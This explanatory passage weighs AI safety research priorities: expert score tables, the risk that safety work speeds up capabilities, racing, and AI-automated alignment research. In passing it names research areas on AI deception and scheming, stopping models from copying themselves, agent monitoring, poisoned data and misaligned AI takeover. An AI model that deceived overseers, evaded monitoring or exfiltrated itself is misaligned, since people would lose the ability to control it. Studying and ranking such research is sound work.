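Another commenter pointed out that the low score for robustness depends on how companies decide when to release a system. If a company waits until a system reaches a fixed level of reliability, robustness research brings the release forward but doesn't make the released system more reliable.

The commenter thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed s, and release a system when

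r + s ≥ Y

Say Y is 10 and a system has reliability 4 and speed 5, so it isn't ready. If robustness researchers raise its reliability to 5, the company releases a system with reliability 5. If they don't, engineers may raise its speed to 6 instead, and the company releases one with reliability 4. Under this rule, robustness research makes the systems that people use more reliable but slower.

Critch answered that he had more or less assumed the fixed level. He thought reliability matters so much in decisions about real-world technology that one can roughly treat it as the only factor. He expected slower progress on robustness to delay the release of powerful AI much more than it would improve safety at release.

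Neither side offered data. Adversarial training is some evidence against Critch, because most users of image classifiers forgo its extra reliability in favor of accuracy and lower computing costs, as the commenter's rule predicts. But adversarial training may be a special case. Customers soon notice if a car can't drive in snow, and the company that sells it loses sales. A weakness that only an attacker would exploit, or that shows up once in a million uses, is easier to ignore. The fixed level therefore looks most realistic for ordinary failures and least realistic for the rare, extreme ones that matter most for catastrophic risk. Under either rule, the research can also lead to an earlier release, and an assessor has to weigh that lost time against any gain in reliability.

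The commenter also objected that out-of-distribution research aims to find out whether a system will keep a property in use when people could test for it only during training, and that much of the danger from AI may lie in the gap between training and use. Critch accepts that the area bears on his example of an operation repeated a million times, but he credits this under educational value, not helpfulness.

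### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve problems, giving each one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove, and it is higher for a problem that bears on many kinds of existential failure. Neglectedness is how little others have explored the problem. They expect a problem to be neglected if it involves values that markets ignore, requires unusual skills, mainly concerns rare disasters or the far future, or does not seem respectable. Tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring, and measurable benchmarks are a good sign.

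| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trojans | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Power aversion | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Value clarification (AI that can do moral philosophy) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
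| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for better decisions by leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a rough sketch and do not combine the columns. Multiplying them puts honest AI, power aversion, moral decision-making and cyberdefence tied at the top with 18, and transparency at the bottom with 3. Ten of the twelve problems get the top score for importance, so the other two columns almost entirely determine the order. In a companion post, Hendrycks likewise described power aversion and moral decision-making as extremely neglected.

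Hendrycks and Mazeika rate only a restricted version of each problem, because they want all this work to avoid advancing general capabilities. Their high rating for cyberdefence covers software that detects threats, but not software that breaks into systems to test them. They describe the work on leaders' decisions as tentative because it may be impossible to do without advancing general capabilities.

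### The 2025 expert survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) consulted far more people for *Expert Survey*. Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Many of those invited had written papers used as examples of the areas. Fifty-three people responded between December 2024 and March 2025, and about half of those who described their work were academics. Respondents chose the broad categories that matched their expertise and rated only areas within them.

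For each area, they indicated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving its core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers and multiplied the averages:

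Promise = importance × tractability

The maximum is 5 × 5 = 25. They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. These are the ten highest of the other 76, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
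| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Measuring how groups of agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
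| Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Most of these areas study what AI systems can do or are doing. The mathematical theory of deep learning ranked near the bottom, and the study of how training algorithms search for good solutions scored 4.67.

O'Brien and colleagues also picked out eight areas that respondents considered very important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. They describe all eight as either security engineering or deep understanding of models. The areas that fit are:

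- controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- encrypting the weights and managing the keys
- securing the supply chain for hardware and software
- running models in isolated, confidential computing environments
- stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere
- detecting altered models or poisoned training data
- understanding how language models reason
- eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.

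They recommend larger programmes lasting several years for areas like these. But "not tractable" overstates what the raters thought. Only access control and preventing self-copying averaged below the neutral score of 3, both at 2.75. Understanding how language models reason averaged 3.5 for tractability and a perfect 5 for importance, which also put it twelfth among the most promising areas.

### Why the rankings disagree

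Conventional robustness work ranks in the middle or lower in all three sets of scores, but for different reasons. Critch thinks companies will do the work anyway and use it to release AI sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider adversarial robustness as important as anything on their list, but think many researchers already work on it. The survey's raters doubted its importance, rating it 3.25 on average, and it came 65th of 76.

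The importance ratings probably differ because the two groups had different problems in mind. Survey respondents read a description of small, carefully crafted changes to a model's input, while Hendrycks and Mazeika were thinking of a powerful AI system that searches for any flaw in a second system that judges it. They also give anomaly detection full marks for importance, because they picture an operator who is watching for problems and could be warned about a rogue system. Critch, who pictures a company that wants to release its product, discusses the same kind of work under out-of-distribution robustness. He recommends one of Hendrycks's papers on it, but only as something to learn from.

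Interpretability has the joint highest helpfulness score in Critch's 2020 table, while transparency, the nearest entry in Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 table, has the weakest combination of ratings. Both sources agree that the area matters, but they differ on how neglected it is. Critch rated its neglect 6/10, and Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it one dot out of three. Much of this difference comes from their definitions. Critch measured neglect by lack of progress and Hendrycks and Mazeika by lack of researchers, so a field with many people and few results is neglected by his definition but not by theirs. A newcomer to such a field should consider why the people already in it have made so little progress.

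In the 2025 survey, different kinds of interpretability research ranked far apart. Checking whether existing methods really work came 13th, with strong agreement among the raters. Feature and circuit analysis, which traces a model's behaviour to particular internal parts, came 60th. The seven people who rated its importance gave an average of 3.43, but the standard deviation was about 1.7 on a scale four points wide, so the average hides a dispute about whether the work matters at all. A single score for "interpretability" would also have hidden the difference between the two kinds of research.

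Preference learning does badly everywhere, though again for different reasons. Critch objects that it speeds up deployment. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave it out of their 2022 table and warn that learning what users like can amount to making models smarter. They prefer research on lasting human values, so their table includes moral decision-making and value clarification. The closest area in the survey may be training models on feedback from other AI systems, which came 69th. Its ten raters gave it low scores for both importance (3.1) and what $10 million would achieve (2.8). They rated the area only once and gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether they shared either concern.

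The commenter who questioned the robustness score also defended alignment research, which includes preference learning. They argued that if developers can control what their systems try to do, the systems are less likely to be very good at doing things nobody wants. Critch replied that giving everyone an obedient and powerful assistant might make society less stable, and that he thought existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than single systems disobeying their users. Another reader accepted that companies have strong incentives to get this right, but still estimated a 10% chance of this kind of existential failure if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. On that estimate, work that removed a tenth of the danger would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a score of 1/10 would be far too low. Technical results in preference learning would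 not settle this disagreement about where the risk comes from.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Critch's scores out of 10 are subjective judgments, not measurements. An 8/10 does not mean eight times as much risk reduction as a 1/10, and another person with the same beliefs might have written 6 or 9. The reasoning beside each score is the useful part, because readers can disagree with a particular step.

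The survey's averages often come from very few people. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three chose "strongly agree". If one had chosen "neutral" instead, the area's promise score would have fallen to about 18.4 and its rank from first to sixth. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, which ranked sixth, and their ratings were similar, so its rank is better supported than the top area's. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional.

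Multiplying the answers also treats the five options as evenly spaced, but the distance from "neutral" to "agree" need not equal the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree". The product depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers too. If the options were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, access control would fall from 44th to 48th, because the new numbering penalises an area more for one weak rating. Most areas near the top would barely move, so this problem matters less than the shortage of raters.

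The wording of the importance statement is a more serious problem. Someone who believes an area would cut severe harm by a tenth and someone who believes it would halve that harm can both strongly agree that the reduction is significant. The threshold of 100 deaths is also far below extinction. An area could get a perfect score for preventing industrial accidents and have no bearing on human survival, so a funder concerned with existential risk can't simply adopt the ranking.

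Specialists rated their own fields, so they may have favoured them, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the survey was anonymous. They can't all have done so, because the few people who rated the theory of deep learning had chosen it as matching their expertise and gave its four areas between 2 and 2.67 for importance. A harder problem is that different people rated different fields, so a high score may reflect either a promising area or generous raters. The same doubt applies to the finding that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, since most researchers would say that about something in their own field.

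Specialisation also left gaps in the ranking, which omits all the areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy because too few respondents rated them. Accountability shares first place in Critch's table, so the survey neither supports nor contradicts one of his strongest recommendations.

### Useless or harmful?

A low score can mean that research does nothing, that it does harm, or that it does a lot of both good and harm. Critch's scale has no negative numbers, although he took harmful uses into account. He gave agent foundations 3/10 because some contributions could be extremely helpful and others could help advertisers, for example, to manipulate public opinion. A reader who later reviewed the post was surprised that the 3 meant this. The difference matters to someone choosing a field, because they can safely join a useless field and improve it, but in a risky one they need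 to be careful about which problems they take on and who will use the results.

The 2025 survey had no question about harmful side effects. A respondent who believed that success in an area would make AI more dangerous could only strongly disagree that it would reduce severe harm. That answer earned one point, the same as for an area with no effect. The lowest possible promise score was 1 × 1 = 1, so no area could be rated as harmful.

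Respondents did raise the issue in their written comments. One worried that research on predicting how abilities emerge, the highest-ranked area, would also advance dual-use capabilities, offsetting its safety benefits. Another comment concerned monitoring AI agents, which ranked fourth, and raised its overlap with surveillance and the need to keep it out of direct government control. O'Brien and colleagues report both concerns, but neither affects the scores.

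### Critch's forecasts and the field in 2026

Critch predicted that all ten areas would be less neglected in 2030 than in 2020. Nobody appears to have rescored them using his definitions, so a comparison with 2026 has to rely on indirect evidence.

The forecast of 0/10 for preference learning looks sound because companies now routinely train chatbots on judgements about which answers are better, and they have strong commercial reasons to continue. The forecast of 2/10 for interpretability looks optimistic. Respondents in 2025 still regarded understanding how language models reason as extremely important and fairly hard, and the models have become more complex since. Neglect in Critch's sense can rise while a field grows if the need for results grows faster. AI systems that do more of the research could still meet that need by 2030.

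He also predicted 0/10 for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Yet all six of the survey's areas on interactions between agents ranked in the top 18, which O'Brien and colleagues took as a sign of growing concern. The forecast may still be right about the field as he defined it. Critch expected the field to become popular as a source of training methods without becoming more civic-minded, and researchers could get much better at training groups of agents while making very little progress on safety.

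The scorers had more difficulty with areas that hardly existed. Tests for dangerous abilities dominate the top of the 2025 survey, but neither Critch's table nor the 2022 table lists them as an area. Critch deliberately covered only topics on which groups were already publishing. The 2025 survey's list was longer but also incomplete, as respondents suggested 16 further directions. Within months, O'Brien and colleagues noted that new reasoning models had brought challenges that their list did not include.

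### Priorities by agreement

Another approach is to list the research priorities that most experts accept, but not rank them. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of an international conference of AI scientists in April 2025, sorts research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. O'Brien and colleagues count it among several high-quality overviews that do not try to rank research areas.

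A list like this contains no invented precision, and scientists from rival countries and companies can sign it, partly because it avoids the questions that divided the scorers. Almost everyone can agree that robustness belongs on a list of safety research, including people who think one more robustness paper would achieve nothing. An unpopular judgement, such as Critch's 1/10 for preference learning, can't appear in a consensus document even if it is correct. But a government that can pay for only three of the listed programmes still has to rank them, and if officials do that privately, their mistakes are harder to correct than those in a researcher's published table.

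## When does safety research raise risk by advancing capabilities?

Critch rated preference learning 1/10 partly because he thought it would bring powerful AI sooner. The same concern applies to any safety method that makes models more capable or useful. A funder who shares this concern has to weigh how much a method improves safety against how much sooner it might bring powerful AI.

### Models A, B and C

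A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work aimed at safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three models, A, B and C, and only C involves such a gain. In invented scores out of 100, A might have 50 for both safety and general capability, B might have 60 for safety and 50 for general capability, and C might have 60 for both. A researcher who measures only safety would call B and C equally good.

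Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that a more capable model can be safer because it makes fewer mistakes. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause damage by accident, and one that plans further ahead may avoid steps it can't undo. But they distinguish intellectual virtues from moral ones. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind, and foresight helps a malicious agent as much as a careful one.

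Some safety goals include a capability goal. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty (asserting only what one believes). Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on the other two. One critic doubted that this removes the problem, because confident falsehoods were a major obstacle to selling AI products and fixing them would be worth a lot of money. Higher sales aren't a capabilities externality by Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition, since a model can sell better without reasoning better, but they could still bring dangerous systems closer.

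### The anomaly-detection plot

Hendrycks and Mazeika plot image classifiers' accuracy against their skill at anomaly detection, which they measure with a score called AUROC. This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

Ordinary classifiers lie close to a rising line on the plot, and a technique earns credit for safety only if it lifts a classifier above that line. If the line continued straight, a classifier with perfect accuracy would still score only about 88%, misjudging roughly one pair in eight. Safety research is therefore needed too, because better classifiers alone would not solve the problem.

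Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule for improving the safety-capabilities balance is to measure and report a method's effects on both, and preferably to leave general capabilities roughly unchanged. Whether a method satisfies the rule depends on its measured effects rather than its field, so the answer can change. Adversarial training currently lowers accuracy on ordinary images. If somebody found a version that raised accuracy more than any other technique, companies would adopt it for its accuracy, and safety researchers who follow the rule should then work on something else.

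ImageNet accuracy is a narrow measure of general capability, and later researchers have replaced such single measures with a capabilities score drawn from many benchmarks. Even with a better measure, the plot can't show whether a gain in safety justifies a gain in capability, because its two axes have no common unit. The critic who raised the commercial value of honesty thought that ten units of safety with one unit of capability were better than one unit of safety alone, if both took the same labour.

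### Ratios and gaps

Hendrycks and Mazeika also describe the aim as improving "a safety-capabilities ratio", though they qualify the phrase with "so to speak". Taken literally, the ratio can be misleading because it can improve while the gap between safety and capability widens. For example, if safety rises from 2 to 4 and capability rises from 10 to 18, the ratio improves from 0.20 to 0.22, but the gap widens from 8 to 14.

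It might seem that assessors should use the gap instead. But both measures depend on how people choose to number the scales, as they can see by renumbering the same change in two other ways:

| Numbering | Safety | Capability | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 → 4 | 10 → 18 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 8 → 14 |
| Capability counted from 8 instead of 0 | 2 → 4 | 2 → 10 | 1.00 → 0.40 | 0 → 6 |
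| Safety scores multiplied by 5 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 18 | 1.00 → 1.11 | 0 → −2 |

The models are identical in all three rows, but the ratio gets worse with the second numbering, and safety overtakes capability with the third. Another problem with using a ratio is that halving a model's capability doubles it, even if the model is no safer in any other way.

A gap between two quantities is meaningful only if both are on the same scale. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a toy model from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that puts both on one scale. The capability frontier is the level of capability a developer has reached, and the safety range is the highest level the developer could handle safely. Development is safe only while the safety range is above the frontier. If the numbers in the first row were levels of this kind, the developer was already in danger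 at the start and is now in more danger, regardless of the ratio. However, nobody can measure the safety range for systems that don't exist yet.

### Converting speed into risk

Another solution is to express both effects as changes in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a new method cuts the risk by 2 percentage points but also brings dangerous systems forward by three months. Other safety research was cutting the risk by 1 point a year, and three fewer months of it cost a quarter of a point. The method still helps:

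Net reduction = 2 − (1 × 0.25) = 1.75 points

More generally,

Net reduction = B − r × t

where B is the method's direct benefit, r is how fast the risk was falling anyway, and t is how much sooner dangerous systems arrive. The method breaks even when t = B/r, which is two years in this example. Other inputs give different answers:

| What changes | B (points) | r (points a year) | t (months) | Net reduction (points) |
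|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| The externality is ten times as large | 2 | 1 | 30 | −0.50 |
| Other safety research is ten times as productive | 2 | 10 | 3 | −0.50 |
| Developers have only a one-in-ten chance of adopting the safeguard | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | −0.05 |
| A rival was about to publish an equally good safeguard with no externality | 0 | 1 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Each year of waiting adds a point of risk | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2.25 |

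Companies probably often adopt the capability gains from safety research because they are profitable, but ignore the safeguards that came with them. The harm from such research can therefore be much more certain than the benefit.

Faster AI progress would itself be an advantage if less careful developers were catching up, or if some other danger were growing that advanced AI could help to prevent. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, with the second possibility in mind.

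Nobody knows any of the three inputs. B depends on whether a method tested on today's models will work on much stronger ones. No one has observed the probability of catastrophe fall, so r is a guess, and people even disagree about whether it is positive.

Rough estimates of t exist. In the discussion under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay about human-feedback training, one participant guessed that raising total investment in AI by 2–5% would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work, by one or two weeks. The guess was less than a week if the extra money came in a single year. With r at 1 point a year, a two-week acceleration would add about 0.04 points of risk, so even a modest safety benefit would outweigh it.

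Time saved at one step isn't always time saved overall, so t is easy to overestimate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives modelled examples of delays. If a developer postponed a large training run by six weeks but continued its other research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If developers waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effect of a delay could therefore be less than a tenth of its length or twice its length, depending on where it occurs. If a safety paper saves a laboratory six weeks, the effect presumably also depends on which step it shortens.

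### How a result spreads

The simplest way safety research advances capabilities is direct reuse, where a capabilities team applies a safety technique to its own work. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an online guide to projects that serve both purposes, lists many candidates, including ways to improve a model's factual accuracy, give it feedback on each step of its reasoning, and get it to correct its own mistakes. The guide recommends such work to capabilities researchers partly because it can help them launch products, and they could use all three techniques without any interest in alignment. The effect usually shows up on benchmarks, so Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements can detect it.

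Tests of a model's capabilities can't detect the effect of making deployment cheaper or easier. A safeguard may leave a model's abilities unchanged but make a company willing to release it. Suppose a company will release a system only if it believes the chance of disaster is below 1%. Safety research lowers the true chance from 5% to 3% and the company's estimate from 2% to 0.9%. The system is now safer, but the company releases it, so the risk to the public rises from zero to 3%. Even a company with accurate estimates might accept too much risk, because other people would bear most of the losses from extinction.

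This result holds only if the company would not have released the system without the research. If competition would have made it release the system anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 5% to 3%. Defenders of safety research also point out that the argument would count against any public discussion of the dangers of AI, since that might attract investors too, but few people conclude that the dangers should stay secret.

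Safety research can also advance capabilities by attracting investment. When a safety technique helps a product succeed, the product attracts investors and competitors, who then pay for research unrelated to the technique. It is very hard to say how much credit or blame the technique deserves for this, because the product's design, price and publicity also contributed to its success.

Some results in AI research matter mostly because later discoveries depend on them. Some lines of research lead to advanced AI that people can control and others to advanced AI that they can't, and groups with very different aims are pursuing these lines at the same time. A result is dual-use in this sense if it is an important prerequisite for both kinds of AI. Nuclear technology is dual-use in a more familiar sense, because the same technology can produce electricity or bombs. With a shared prerequisite, the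 harm may be several discoveries away, and its size depends on what other groups choose to work on.

Developing methods for judging research done by AI is an example of safety research that could advance capabilities. The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* observes that research is hard to evaluate and that AI researchers could learn to exploit flaws in the evaluation. Alignment researchers have to solve this problem before they can trust an AI system to do safety research. A company could then use their solution to automate its capabilities research.

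A single paper may matter even in a large field, because the relevant part of the field may be small. One researcher counted about fifty papers on robustness in deep learning at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022, and guessed that the equivalent of only about ten people were working on the kind of robustness that very advanced AI would need. The count of papers covers only one conference, so it exaggerates the influence of a single paper. Even so, researchers who think about advanced AI sooner than others are more likely to reach a dangerous prerequisite first.

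### Is it worth advancing capabilities to study stronger models?

Some people advance capabilities deliberately because they believe safety research depends on it. One reason is that weak models may not have the problems that matter. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also accept that results from weaker systems often may not carry over to stronger ones.

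In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika rejected the argument that safety researchers should build stronger models in order to study them. They thought researchers could study plenty of important, neglected problems with existing models. Other people would build stronger models anyway, and safety researchers could use those. Much of the benefit of starting early comes from making the easiest discoveries first, and most of those will still be available later. But waiting works only if safety researchers can get proper access to other people's models.

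Amodei's argument also holds only for a limited time. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight into alignment, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, r in the formula was close to zero in 2023 and is large in 2026, so someone could consistently have favoured speed then and delay now. But better training methods keep working after extra time becomes valuable, so a discovery that sped up the field in 2023 may still be speeding it up in 2026.

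Another argument concerns overhangs, which are stocks of unused potential, such as computing power or known techniques, that someone could suddenly turn into much more capable AI. Christiano argued that holding back progress leads people to underestimate AI for longer and makes the eventual change more abrupt. Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that removing an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew of the technique. Once it became public, developers trained models to use it, which made them significantly more capable.

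The example supports Conjecture's claim that obscurity slowed progress, but it doesn't show that the delay made anyone safer, because the technique could still be found and the models were getting stronger in the meantime. Whether an overhang is worth leaving alone depends on how much useful safety research people do before somebody exploits it.

### Do safety-minded developers need to be at the frontier?

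Anthropic sells some of the most capable models in the world, and Amodei defends this strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy the safety practices of a successful company. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

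Amodei admits that this influence is strongest for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but he has obvious reasons to judge his own company kindly. Outsiders can't easily check his claim, because it depends on a comparison with a world in which Anthropic never existed. They could, however, look for evidence of the mechanism he describes by examining when and why rival companies adopted particular safety practices.

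Hendrycks and Mazeika criticised research teams that want to win the AI race because they believe their own motives are purest. They doubted that any team could keep a large lead, and thought that even if one could, more safety research might be a better use of the resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a lead might not last because competitors can train their models on the leader's outputs, and state spies could probably steal the model itself. These objections apply less to Amodei's argument, because he explicitly rejects rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and thinks a company can influence the industry to some extent without being first.

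Other researchers defend the more modest position that safety researchers should do the most useful safety work available and accept its side effects on capabilities. The critic who preferred ten units of safety guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored these side effects completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, while the same number of extra people working on capabilities would speed it up by about 3%. Over ten years, 1% is about five weeks and 3% is nearly four months. These guesses suggest that safety researchers can worry much less about side effects than about advancing capabilities on purpose.

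### Would others do it anyway?

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for leaving capabilities to others because so many people already work on them. The same fact can also serve as an excuse for advancing capabilities, since the advance would happen anyway. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, an online project proposal written when GPT-2 was new, calls this the best argument for not worrying about externalities, and suggests that someone else would probably do the work within six months. Its author had avoided some ambitious capabilities projects out of caution, and each time another researcher carried out the idea soon afterwards. The author also warned that nobody seemed to have studied the question systematically, and that people who want to continue their research have a motive not to look too closely.

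If an advance in capabilities would soon happen anyway, the safety benefit of making it early is also smaller. For example, if another group would build a stronger model six months later, a safety researcher who builds it now gains only six months of extra access to it.

Conjecture argues that even simple ideas could go unused because few researchers work at the cutting edge and, before ChatGPT, they faced little commercial pressure. Chain-of-thought prompting is one example. Conjecture also warns that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher accepted them.

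Its other argument is that early progress is exponential, so a small step now leads to a big difference later. This is true of how capable AI will be on a given date, but not of how soon it becomes dangerous. If capability doubles every year, a single gain of 5% brings every later level forward by

log₂(1.05) ≈ 0.07 years

or about 26 days, and it makes no difference whether the gain comes early or late. An early gain does more only if it also raises the rate of growth, for example by attracting investment.

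Conjecture concludes that anyone who wants to advance capabilities for the sake of alignment should have overwhelming evidence. It reasons that capabilities research already brings money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it more readily, and that a single group can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. Both are good reasons to distrust such arguments. But when nobody knows B, r or t, overwhelming evidence will almost never exist, so this standard is close to a ban in practice.

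### Safety research at each level of capability

People who favour speed sometimes argue that slowing AI would gain little, because safety researchers would have to wait longer for the stronger models they need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that what matters is how much safety research people complete before AI reaches each level of capability, rather than how much they complete each year. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the models at each level before stronger ones replace them.

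Suppose that 90 people work on capabilities and 10 on safety, and that dangerous AI requires another 900 researcher-years of capabilities work. It will arrive in ten years, after 100 researcher-years of safety work. If 90 more people work on capabilities, it will arrive in five years, after only 50. Faster capabilities progress still reduces the safety work done if stronger models make safety researchers more productive, because the researchers have less time with each model.

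The argument for slowing capabilities fails if only careful developers slow down. Amodei opposes a complete pause mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country's own choices influence whether its rivals race, and that agreements and deterrence could slow everyone.

They also argue that competition between developers makes some safety research useless. A test for dangerous abilities prevents harm only if someone can stop work on a model that fails it, and competition makes stopping harder. Such tests took several of the top places in the 2025 expert survey, whose respondents rated how much successful research would reduce severe harm. How much a test reduces harm depends heavily on whether developers can act on a bad result despite competition.

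Some protective measures don't depend on stronger models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophic risk from AI, including misuse by whoever controls it and wars to prevent a rival from getting it first. Technical alignment would remove only one of them, the risk that misaligned AI takes over. The others require laws, treaties and institutions. These take years to develop, and faster AI progress does little to speed them up.

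### Automated safety research

The most ambitious argument for advancing capabilities is that AI will solve the safety problem itself. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align more powerful systems. If AI can do years of safety research in months, that might seem to outweigh the few months lost by advancing capabilities, though a system that can do safety research can probably do capabilities research too.

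Using the same invented field of 100 people, the effect of automation depends on how it divides between the two kinds of work:

| Situation | Time until dangerous AI | Safety research by then (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|
| People do all the research | 10 years | 100 |
| AI makes all research 10 times faster | 1 year | 100 |
| AI makes capabilities research 10 times faster and safety research 4 times faster | 1 year | 40 |
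| AI makes all research 10 times faster, and half of it is on safety | 1.8 years | 900 |
| AI makes all research 10 times faster, and 5% of it is on safety | 11 months | 47 |

Speeding up all research equally leaves the amount of safety research unchanged. Moving effort into safety could bring very large gains, but competition discourages this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing developers to use most of their human and AI labour to improve capabilities and fend off rivals. They note that OpenAI disbanded its team for automated alignment in 2024, after reportedly breaking a promise to give this work 20% of its computing power.

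The third row would also be realistic if safety research is harder to check than capabilities research. A capabilities team can see whether a new training method improves a model's scores, but a safety team can't easily tell whether a proposed safeguard would hold against a system much more capable than any that exists. If people have to examine safety results slowly and carefully, safety research will speed up less.

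In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and warned that capabilities might then advance too fast for people to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

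Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors, and that companies must slow down. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could achieve a great deal. Lifland also wants more time for safety research, but he thinks Amodei expects too much from a short delay. Lifland believes many years of slowdown are necessary, even allowing for what he calls the companies' "nebulous" plans to use AI for safety research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

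Amodei and Lifland come closest to agreeing on a waiting period. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. Lifland calls this promising but too short. In his group's modelling, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

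As Amodei words it, the proposal would let developers use the new model for safety research during the wait, which would move the field towards the fourth row of the table. Inspectors would then have to decide which projects count as safety research. A company that spent those months teaching its model to evaluate research reliably could truthfully say the work was for safety, then use the results to automate capabilities research as soon as the wait ended.

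## Can benchmarks show that safety has improved by more than general capability?

To support a claim that a new model is safer than the last one, companies often cite a higher score on a safety benchmark. The score may have risen only because the new model is more capable. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika looked for this effect in image classifiers by plotting anomaly detection against accuracy. In *Safetywashing* (2024), they joined Ren, Basart and others to look for it in language models and across a wide range of safety benchmarks.

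### One number for general capability

Ren and colleagues start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. The twelve benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense, reading, reasoning and mathematics. The team analysed 27 base models, which have learned to continue text, separately from 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

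They rescale each benchmark's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise a benchmark with scores from 10% to 90% would count for more than one with scores from 60% to 80%.

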